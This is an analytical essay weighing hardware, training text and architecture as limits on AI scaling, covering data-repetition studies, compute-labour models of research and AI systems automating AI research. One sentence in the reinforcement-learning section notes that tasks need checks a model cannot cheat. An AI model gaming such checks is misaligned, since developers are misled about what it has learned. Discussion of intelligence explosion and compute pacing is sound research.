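The analyst who estimated how memory limits model size has also projected the size of the largest pretraining runs. The analyst assumes that a run lasts three months, achieves 40% of the chips' rated 8-bit speed and uses roughly a third of a company's computing power, and that a leading company has 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 40 at the end of 2030.

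| Models of | Power for pretraining | Training FLOPs | Text the run would ideally use | Multiple of available text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion tokens | 0.8 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 trillion | 1.75 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 4.5 |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 trillion | 10 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion | 15 |

Projected growth in computation slows from about 3.9-fold a year before 2028 to 2.2-fold a year afterwards. Between 2026 and 2028, power grows tenfold and computation per watt only 1.5-fold. Between 2028 and 2031, power grows 3.7-fold and computation per watt about threefold. The later growth therefore depends much more on better chips, and the projection's figures for them are guesses about a generation Nvidia has not yet released. The projected power will also not be available if the companies' revenue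 disappoints.

### Why sparser models want more text

The projected shortfall in text is based on a guess that about 200 trillion tokens of unique training data exist, perhaps half of them text and the rest images, sound and video. A critic of the projection replied that companies may have far more data, including code they collect from users of their programming tools.

The amount of text a run needs depends on the architecture. If the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters is r, the rule C = 6 × N × D gives

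D = √(r × C / 6)

The analyst takes r from published experiments. It is about 40 for a dense model, 120 for a mixture of experts that uses one in eight of its parameters for each token, and 240 for one that uses one in thirty. A sparser model does less arithmetic per token for its size, so the same amount of compute can process more text. It also needs more text, because each expert trains on only a fraction of it. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, the formula gives the following amounts.

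| Design | Text wanted | Multiple of 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters active | 370 trillion tokens | 1.8 |
| One in 8 active | 630 trillion | 3.2 |
| One in 30 active | 890 trillion | 4.5 |

According to the analyst's figures, when text is plentiful, switching from the dense design to the sparsest of these designs is equivalent to having about six times as much computation. A developer who switches to get around a shortage of chips makes the shortage of text worse, and the advantage shrinks when there is too little text.

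A developer who runs short of text can repeat it or train a larger model on less of it. The analyst splits the shortfall evenly between these two methods. In 2028, the model would have 2.1 times as many active parameters as would otherwise be best and would train on the text 2.1 times. In 2031, both numbers would be 3.9.

### What is a repeated token worth?

A widely used rule, from a 2023 study, holds that up to four passes over a text are almost as good as fresh text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested this with models of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes. They compared each model with others of the same size that had seen only fresh text, and calculated how much fresh text would have given the same result. In a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of all repeats fell to one half after

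passes ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D includes the repeats. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Order matters as well: repeating one part of the text several times before moving on to the next did much more harm than going through the whole text again.

When the amount of unique data is fixed, more computation eventually raises the loss. With 500 million unique tokens, the fitted curves put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. A larger model or more passes would raise it, at least with the fixed training recipe used here.

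Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, 2026) are more pessimistic about repeating text to train large models. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters and fitted a formula that limits how much fresh text can be replaced by repetition, however many passes a developer makes. The limit falls as models grow and as they get more text per parameter. Extrapolated to larger models, the formula gives four as the recommended number of passes only for models of about 3 billion parameters with a typical amount of text, and fewer beyond that.

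For the projected model of 2031, with 48 trillion active parameters, the two formulas give very different results. Under Chai and Xiong's formula, repeats would keep at least half their value for about 5.3 passes, so 3.9 passes would be reasonable. Under Qin and colleagues' formula, repetition could never be worth more than about 8% extra text. Both extrapolations cover a factor of roughly 100,000 in model size, so neither deserves much trust. Both teams also used dense models. If repetition in a mixture-of-experts model depends on total rather than active parameters, even Chai and Xiong's limit falls to 2.3 passes.

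Chai and Xiong have the better method, because they estimate the value of repeating data from measured training runs, while Qin and colleagues infer it from a fitted scaling law, in which small errors in loss become large errors in that value. But both teams agree on the worrying point that larger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed amount of text. In Chai and Xiong's experiments on a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

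Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, used this to work out how large a model to train and how many passes to make over the data, then tested the results. Their law adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes times the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the fullest version of the law gave an optimum of 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better).

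### Unlimited computation, limited text

Better training methods can get more out of the same text. In Kim and colleagues' best measured result, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each matched the standard approach trained on 3.75 times as much text. They extrapolated that the saving would reach 5.17-fold with unlimited computation. Stronger weight decay contributed to these gains, and Lovelace and colleagues help explain how, as it cut the overfitting penalty by about 70% in their experiments.

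| Method | Saving in text | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| One large model with strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1× | Standard training with repeats |
| Five such models, averaged (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75× | Standard training with repeats |
| Extra practice with some input words hidden | 1.3× | Strong weight decay |
| Rephrased copies of each document | 1.5× | A baseline without synthetic text |
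| Documents with added explanations | 1.8× | A baseline without synthetic text |

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the result for hidden words in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, and the last two rows come from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). The gains from synthetic documents add to those from averaging several models, but nobody has shown that all the savings in the table multiply together.

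Averaging five models takes five times as much computation per answer, but most of the extra computation is avoidable. Kim and colleagues used eight models of 300 million parameters to write training text for a single new model of the same size, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. Averaging also worked on a somewhat larger scale, when they continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight averaged copies scored 40.6% on mathematics tests, while a standard run on the full set of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

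A 3.75-fold saving would cover most of the shortfall projected for 2028, but it needs far more computation. The five models used roughly 10,000 times as many FLOPs as a balanced single pass over the same 200 million tokens. The training run projected for 2031 would have only about 220 times as many FLOPs as a balanced pass over 200 trillion tokens. So even if these methods work at that scale, there may be too few chips in 2031 to get the full benefit.

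### Text and practice that models make themselves

Developers can also have models generate new training text, but that text is limited by what the generating model has learned. In the experiments with synthetic documents, the text came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on vastly more text than the models that used its output. Some of the apparent reduction in the data needed therefore depends on another model's training data, and the developer of the world's best model has no better model to use this way.

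A model's own output can still be useful training data. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on that text mixed with the original. The new model was clearly better than the old one. The generated text contains no new facts, so the gain probably comes from averaging out the errors of separate training runs. Paraphrasing existing text seems to help large models least, though their developers need it most. Qin and colleagues found that it worked better than repeating the original text only for small models with little text, and their formula predicts that it is useless from about 7 billion parameters. However, they paraphrased with a weak model of 1.7 billion parameters, and a better one might help more.

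Reinforcement learning is another way around the shortage of text, because a computer can check a proof or run a program's tests without any human text. But a pass or fail on a 10,000-token attempt gives the model at most one bit of information, whereas ordinary text gives it a correct answer for every token. Developers also need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, and a check that the model cannot cheat.

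Both substitutes for text consist mostly of generating tokens, and memory bandwidth limits how fast chips can do that. A developer who runs out of text therefore needs more HBM, the hardware component in shortest supply.

### When text runs out before hardware

The formula for the ideal amount of text also shows how large a run a given amount of text can support. Solving it for computation gives

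C = 6 × D² / r

Twice as much text therefore supports a training run four times as large. If four passes over the same text were as good as four times as much text, they would support a run 16 times as large. The limits for 200 trillion unique tokens are as follows.

| Design | One pass | Four passes, if repeats are as good as fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters active | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOPs |
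| One in 8 active | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| One in 30 active | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |

The largest training runs of 2026 use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, which is close to the most that sparse models can use in one pass over the available text. If repeating text barely helps very large models, as the formula of Qin and colleagues implies, text becomes the bottleneck for pretraining in about 2027. If four passes over the same text work almost as well as fresh text, it becomes the bottleneck between 2028 and 2030, depending on how sparse the models are.

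Hardware stays the bottleneck for longer if the memory shortage or a fall in investment keeps training runs near their present size, or if companies have several times more usable data than the analyst assumes. It also remains the bottleneck for developers who put most of their computation into reinforcement learning and serving users, because neither uses up text. Text is most likely to run out first for a company that can afford the projected chips, trains very sparse models and still gets most of its gains from pretraining. It is likely to run out soonest in specialised fields where little has been written and computers can't check the answers.

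## Does finding better architectures itself take more hardware?

Finding better architectures takes hardware because researchers need computation to test their ideas. A better architecture still looks like the cheaper way forward when chips and text become harder to add, since it needs ideas more than factories. But if laboratories have more ideas than they can test, a lack of hardware is partly responsible for the shortage of new architectures.

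Experiments already take up most of the hardware used for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, meaning training that did not directly shape the parameters of a public product, and 10% went into final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models are similar. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this computation goes into architecture and how much into data or training methods.

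### Why small trials can mislead

Training every promising design at full size would take more computation than any laboratory can spare. Researchers usually train each design at several small sizes, fit a scaling law to the results, and compare the fitted curves at the size they plan to build. This works well if a design saves the same share of computation at every size, but researchers can miss a saving that grows with scale, as the transformer's did, if they test only small models.

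Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of two designs will be better at 10²⁷ FLOPs, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2026. It trains each design at two smaller sizes and draws a straight line through the results on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that random variation changes each measurement of the avoidable loss by about half a percent (an invented figure), and that the loss falls with computation as fast as it did for Gundlach and colleagues' transformers. The last column shows how much computation one design could appear to save because of this random error alone.

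| Sizes of the trials | Typical error in the comparison at 10²⁷ FLOPs | Saving the error could imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs | 4.0% | 1.5× |
| 10²¹ and 10²³ | 2.5% | 1.3× |
| 10²³ and 10²⁵ | 1.6% | 1.2× |

Most of the new designs of 2025 and 2026 help as much as using 1.25 to 2 times the computation would, so in the smallest trials here they could barely be distinguished from useless ones. The largest trials are much more reliable, but testing each design takes 1% of the computation of the final run. Averaging repeated runs would help too, though halving the error takes four times as many runs.

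### How much computation did past ideas need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the computation in the experiments of the paper that introduced each one. The original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, including all the variants its inventors tested, on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single H100 at its rated speed could do the same work in about 11 hours.

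Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training runs, because they produce the same result as an older method, but more efficiently. Testing them can still take a lot of hardware for a short time. Researchers tested ZeRO, which splits the memory needed for training across many chips, on processors equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited hardware. About half used no more computation than training GPT-2 took, and about half used no more computing power than eight H100s provide. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

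However, the computation used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost no training. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOPs, or about 12 days on a thousand H100s at full speed. That is still far less than a frontier training run, but few universities could afford it.

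These figures leave out the experiments that failed. If nineteen ideas fail for each one that works, and each takes as much computation to test, a success really takes twenty times as much computation as the figures show. They also leave out most of the later work checking that a method still works at scale. The transformer's inventors used little computation, but much of the evidence that transformers keep improving with size came from later studies, such as DeepMind's more than 400 training runs. On the other hand, the researchers could probably have managed with less computation, since having fewer chips would have made them more careful. Barnett's data are good evidence that coming up with an idea can take little computation, but much weaker evidence about how much it takes to find out which ideas belong in a frontier model.

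### Can more researchers replace computation?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research as something a laboratory produces from computation and labour. Their formula for effective research effort is

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computation available for research, L is the amount of labour, and γ sets the weight of each. The quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. The exponent φ describes whether progress makes further ideas easier or harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

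The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more computation per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if σ is below 1, and the scarcer one then limits what the laboratory can do. If σ is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computation, and an extra researcher without it adds nothing to the laboratory's output.

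The table shows how research effort changes if a laboratory adds researchers but no computation, assuming that the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | Twice the researchers | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 4.6× | 330× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The exact elasticity matters a great deal to a laboratory that could run thousands of AI researchers, but hardly at all to one that wants to double its staff, unless the elasticity is close to zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort.

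To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, up to 2024. They compared each company's computation per employee with the ratio of its wages to the rental price of computation. As computation became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes computation and researchers strong substitutes.

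### Counting experiments instead of operations

That estimate treats an operation in 2024 as being worth as much to researchers as one in 2014. But if they have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best current ones, the same number of operations pays for fewer and fewer useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces research computation with the number of near-frontier experiments:

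E = x × (research computation / training computation)

The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small trials. If a trial with a thousandth of the computation is as informative as a full-sized run, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

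The same history supports opposite conclusions because the price of an experiment moved differently from the price of an operation. Suppose the price of an operation halves while frontier training runs grow tenfold, so that a full-sized experiment costs five times as much as before. Suppose also that the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on computation. If we count operations, the laboratory has shifted its spending towards something that became cheaper, as it would with a substitute. If we count experiments, it has shifted its spending towards something that became more expensive, which suggests that it could not do without experiments.

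Which version is better depends on how small a trial can be. It would be right to count operations if 10²⁰ FLOPs were always enough for a trial, and to count experiments if trials had to grow in step with the largest models. The answer is probably in between, and it may vary with the kind of change, since researchers can check a more efficient way of computing attention in minutes, while the benefit of some other changes appears only at large scale.

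The data can't settle the matter, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. In the second version of the calculation, training computation then appears on both sides and cancels out, and the estimated elasticity depends only on how staff numbers changed with prices and training computation.

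Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training computation to the first version should not have changed the result if that version were right. The change would normally count against the first version, but research computation in their data is just a third of training computation, so the addition was likely to change the result whichever version was right.

The ratio is also in doubt. If 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 was experimental, the ratio of experiments to final training runs was nine to one instead of one to three. The two figures differ by a factor of 27 for the same company in the same year, perhaps because they count different things as research. A ratio that was wrong but constant would not affect either estimate of the elasticity. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly so. Whitfill and Wu are cautious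 about both results.

### Five decades of AI research

A longer history gives computation a smaller role. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the output of AI research over about five decades as

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A is a measure of productivity. This is a case with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The exponent 0.2 is a different elasticity. It means that 1% more computing power raises output by 0.2%, so doubling computing power raises it by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%.

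The model fits the numbers of patents and papers well. Both doubled about every ten years while computing power doubled about every two, a difference that an exponent of one-fifth on computing power would explain. But Douglas and Verstyuk inferred the 0.2 from payrolls, not from those data. In a competitive market, an input's share of the income should equal its exponent, and payrolls make up about 80% of the value added by American research and development organisations, which leaves about 0.2.

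An average research organisation is a poor guide to a modern AI laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were only about a third of the cost of developing AI models. By the same reasoning, the exponent on computation would be about two thirds, so doubling computation would raise output by 59% instead of 15%. Papers and patents may not measure progress well either. The available scores on machine-learning tests improved much faster than the number of papers, and Douglas and Verstyuk's combined index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years.

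The model also assumes that a constant share of all computing power went to AI. Nvidia's revenue equaled 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 and 18% in 2022, so AI's share has almost certainly risen. The low exponent may fairly describe AI research when most of it ran on ordinary computers, but it would be unwise to apply it to a laboratory that rents hundreds of thousands of chips.

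### If computation grew half as fast

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes the opposite view, that experiments are the only input to research that matters. Its model has two equations:

time horizon = G(A × C)

growth of A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training computation, E is now experimental computation rather than the number of experiments, and A is again the quality of the algorithms. The function G converts effective compute into a time horizon. If β is positive, the same amount of research improves algorithms by a smaller percentage as they get better.

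If experimental computation grows at a steady rate, the algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. The forecast also assumes that training and experimental computation grow together, so slower growth leaves less computation both for training models and for running experiments to improve them. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of time horizons.

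Time horizons have doubled about every seven months, so with half the growth in computation they would double every 14 months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 hours, would then take 8.6 years instead of 4.3. The forecast itself uses OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in computation slows from about 2028. In the forecast, models reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years.

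The evidence for the model is limited. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, larger training runs lengthened time horizons at a similar rate, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. This supports the link between training computation and abilities, but it does not test the claim that experiments drive algorithmic progress.

An appendix adds research labour to the model, which makes a slowdown milder. Suppose that half of the growth in time horizons comes from training computation, a quarter from computation for experiments and a quarter from research labour. If computation then grows half as fast but labour keeps growing at its old rate, time horizons grow 37.5% more slowly instead of 50%. This may be too optimistic if the researchers are human, because a company that can't afford more chips may not be able to afford more staff either. AI systems could allow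 research labour to keep growing without more staff.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to slow AI down by limiting the computation available for the experiments that research depends on. They estimate that capping research on new capabilities at 15% of a company's computation from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve themselves) by about a year. They call the estimate rough, but they clearly expect research to continue on much less hardware.

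### When AI systems do the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they took, and had its own models rate how far Claude had taken over each one.

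The share of the work Claude does doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one task after another, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Waiting for experiments also limits the speedup. If a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half waiting for training runs to finish, infinitely fast labour would only double its speed, unless it also reduced the number or length of the runs.

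Experts disagree about how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. The article puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at about eight times.

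| Source | Increase in researchers' speed that doubles progress | Effect of doubling researchers' speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40× | 14% faster progress |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | about 8× | 26% |
| Redwood Research | about 5× | 35% |

The last column assumes that each doubling of speed has the same proportional effect. The three figures are judgements rather than measurements, but they all imply that increasing labour alone produces much less than a proportional gain.

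The economic models of 2026 address whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between computation and labour. If the two are substitutes, acceleration requires φ + λ to be above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If they are complements, φ alone has to be above 1. Even a human team of constant size would then make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

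Cunningham and colleagues ask how much one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity for progress to sustain itself, which avoids choosing an elasticity. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both recently about tripled every year, and estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. Those 6.5 points would therefore have to multiply research effort by about 2.7, or raise it by about 15% per point.

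The actual gain seems to be smaller. The best Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that time, the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising. One reason they give that it might stop rising is a shortage of computation for experiments.

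*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) sets two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. AI has to take over new research tasks fast enough, and it has to become cheap enough to run on the tasks it already does. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Running costs were the more likely obstacle. In the central estimate, each doubling of research effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two that acceleration needs.

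But this model uses chips only to run AI researchers. Tadepalli says it leaves out the computation needed for experiments, one of the biggest possible bottlenecks. If experiments are scarce, the true share of cases with self-sustaining acceleration is presumably below 49%.

So far, limits on experiments have not stopped AI from speeding up research. In November 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers, who interviewed staff and had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, believed that much of the acceleration came from AI's help. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations (METR, *Independent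 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the gain came from AI labour and how much from additional chips.

### Cheap ideas and scarce experiments

AI has already made some parts of research much easier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. If proposing and programming an experiment soon takes almost no effort, laboratories will have far more experiments than their chips can run. The Decoder summarises Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement as one in which only computation limits the pace.

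Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research need chips to run on, in addition to the chips used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless a laboratory gets more chips, each chip that runs an AI researcher is one fewer for experiments.

The main reply is that better-chosen experiments save computation. A good researcher notices a bug before a long run starts, stops a failing run early, and designs a small trial that answers the same question as a large one. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this means a higher x. If a laboratory used to need trials a tenth of full size and learns to rely on trials a thousandth of full size, it can run 100 times as many experiments on the same chips. Better judgement can then make up for a shortage of hardware, even if researchers and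 experiments are perfect complements.

There is some evidence that AI judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But judgement can't remove the random error in a small trial or reveal a benefit that appears only in a large one.

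One experiment suggests that good ideas are still scarce too. METR had an AI agent try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people have competed publicly. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on the AI and the chips for its experiments. More computation did little because the agent had run out of good things to try. Human contributors could still find gains for roughly $2,500 in labour per 1%. This was a single run on a task that people had already worked on heavily, and newer models may do better.

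A shortage of chips could also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that many past improvements worked best at large scale because labs expected to have more computation and chose their research accordingly. With a fixed stock of chips, people or AI systems might instead develop methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do. They could test these methods at the scale they planned to use, which would largely remove the need to extrapolate from smaller experiments.

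Architecture is probably one of the last parts of AI research that cheap labour will speed up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making finished models run faster, and less with architectures, which take many resources to check. Progress on the easier problems would still help indirectly. If AI researchers reduce the compute needed to run models, laboratories can use the freed chips to test new architectures at a larger scale.

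## How would the answer change what researchers work on?

A laboratory never has enough chips and researchers to pursue every promising direction, so it has to guess whether hardware or architecture limits scaling more. A project that is valuable under one answer can be nearly worthless under the other.

| What limits models | Research that gains value | Research that loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Low-precision arithmetic, sparser mixtures of experts, keeping large clusters busy | Looped models, averaging several models |
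| Memory | Smaller KV caches, linear and sparse attention, looped models | Adding more experts, faster arithmetic units |
| Architecture | New kinds of layer, tests of how a design's advantage changes with scale | Larger versions of existing designs |
| Data | Synthetic text, stronger weight decay, practice on tasks a computer can check | Sparser mixtures of experts, anything that only speeds up pretraining |

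Mixtures of experts save computation but use more memory and need more training text. Looped models do roughly the opposite, saving memory and text but using more computation. A laboratory that is unsure which of these is its bottleneck can favour work that saves several of them, such as Olmo Hybrid's mixture of linear and full attention, which saves all three.

Prices hint at which case applies. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reported in May 2026 that high-bandwidth memory had become more than six times as expensive in six months. This suggests that memory is the bottleneck, at least for running today's models. But prices can't show how valuable an undiscovered architecture would be.

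### How much computation should go into trials?

Suppose a laboratory has computation C for its next model and spends a share s of it on architecture trials. If the trials produce a design that needs g times less computation for the same result, the final run is worth (1 − s) × g × C of the old design. The trials pay for themselves if

g > 1 / (1 − s)

Spending 10% of one model's budget on finding a new design requires a 1.11x gain to break even, and spending 50% requires a 2x gain. Most of the new designs of 2025 and 2026 gave gains of 1.25x to 2x, which would justify spending at most 20 to 50%.

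A good design is usually useful for more than one model, but many trials find no better design. The table shows how both facts change the required gain. The last column compares average results when only one in five programmes of trials succeeds.

| Share of the first model's budget | Used for one model | Used for three models of equal size | One model, one chance in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11× | 1.03× | 1.6× |
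| 25% | 1.33× | 1.09× | 2.7× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.2× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 1.4× | 46× |

If the gain grows with scale, the relevant figure is the gain at the size of the final run. Suppose a design reduces the computation needed 1.5-fold at 10²³ FLOPs, and the laboratory plans a run of 10²⁷. A constant gain would justify using up to a third of the budget for trials. If the gain grows 1.1-fold with each tenfold increase in computation, as it did for the networks that gain layers during training, the limit rises to about 53%. If it grows 2.4-fold, as it did when transformers replaced LSTMs, the limit is about 94%. These limits account for trials making the final run smaller, which also reduces a gain that depends on scale.

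Laboratories already devote much of their computation to experiments of all kinds. By one estimate, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That share leaves only a tenth for final runs, so the experiments have to make those runs ten times as efficient to compensate. With methods improving threefold a year, a laboratory that divides its compute this way would take about two years to overtake one that puts everything into final runs and never changes its methods. In reality, the second laboratory could copy published methods, which weakens the case for running one's own experiments.

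### What laboratories short of chips have built

US export controls stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China, so Chinese laboratories provide a rough natural experiment in what researchers do when hardware is scarce.

DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, performed no better. V3's mixture-of-experts architecture could explain most of the difference, because it uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, 11 times as many.

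*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, that compresses its stored keys and values. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that the earlier V3.2 needed. These savings required a more complex design. DeepSeek kept many components because it had already tested them, and it does not fully understand why two of its remedies for unstable training work.

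DeepSeek still says it lacks hardware. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes that model's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" and promises more pretraining. When V4 came out, the company charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for the smaller Flash, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and expected Pro's price to fall once Huawei shipped more Ascend 950 chips (Geo News, 2026). Its chief executive has said the problem was never money but bans on chip shipments. Prices are a poor measure of the shortage, though, because DeepSeek made a 75% discount on Pro permanent in May, before the Huawei chips were due in large numbers.

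The two V4 models also show the effect of more hardware unusually clearly. They share most of their design and trained on about the same amount of text, 32 and 33 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, training Pro took about four times as much computation as training the smaller model. Pro also has nearly six times as many total parameters. These are their scores at the highest reasoning setting.

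| Test | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 34.1% | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at the command line) | 56.9% | 67.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 34.8% | 37.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics contest) | 94.8% | 95.2% |

The larger model did better mainly on knowledge and long practical tasks. Both models scored near the maximum on the last two tests, which left little room for a difference. The comparison supports DeepSeek's diagnosis, but it can't separate the effects of extra arithmetic and extra memory for parameters.

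Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, gives more of the credit to architecture, saying that K3's leap came mainly from the company's own innovations, including linear attention, attention residuals and a new optimiser (She Zongming, 2026, *After Two Quiet Months for Chinese Models, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face?*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that K3's successor, released in October, differs mainly in its later training, which used much more computation for reinforcement learning. So Moonshot relied on design for K3 and then on hardware for K3.1 Pro. The two steps may be connected, since K3.1 Pro inherited K3's linear attention, which reduces the computation needed for long attempts during reinforcement learning.

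### How far behind are they?

Both companies release their models' weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon has plenty of chips. The true gaps may be larger, because companies may reach a score privately before they release a model.

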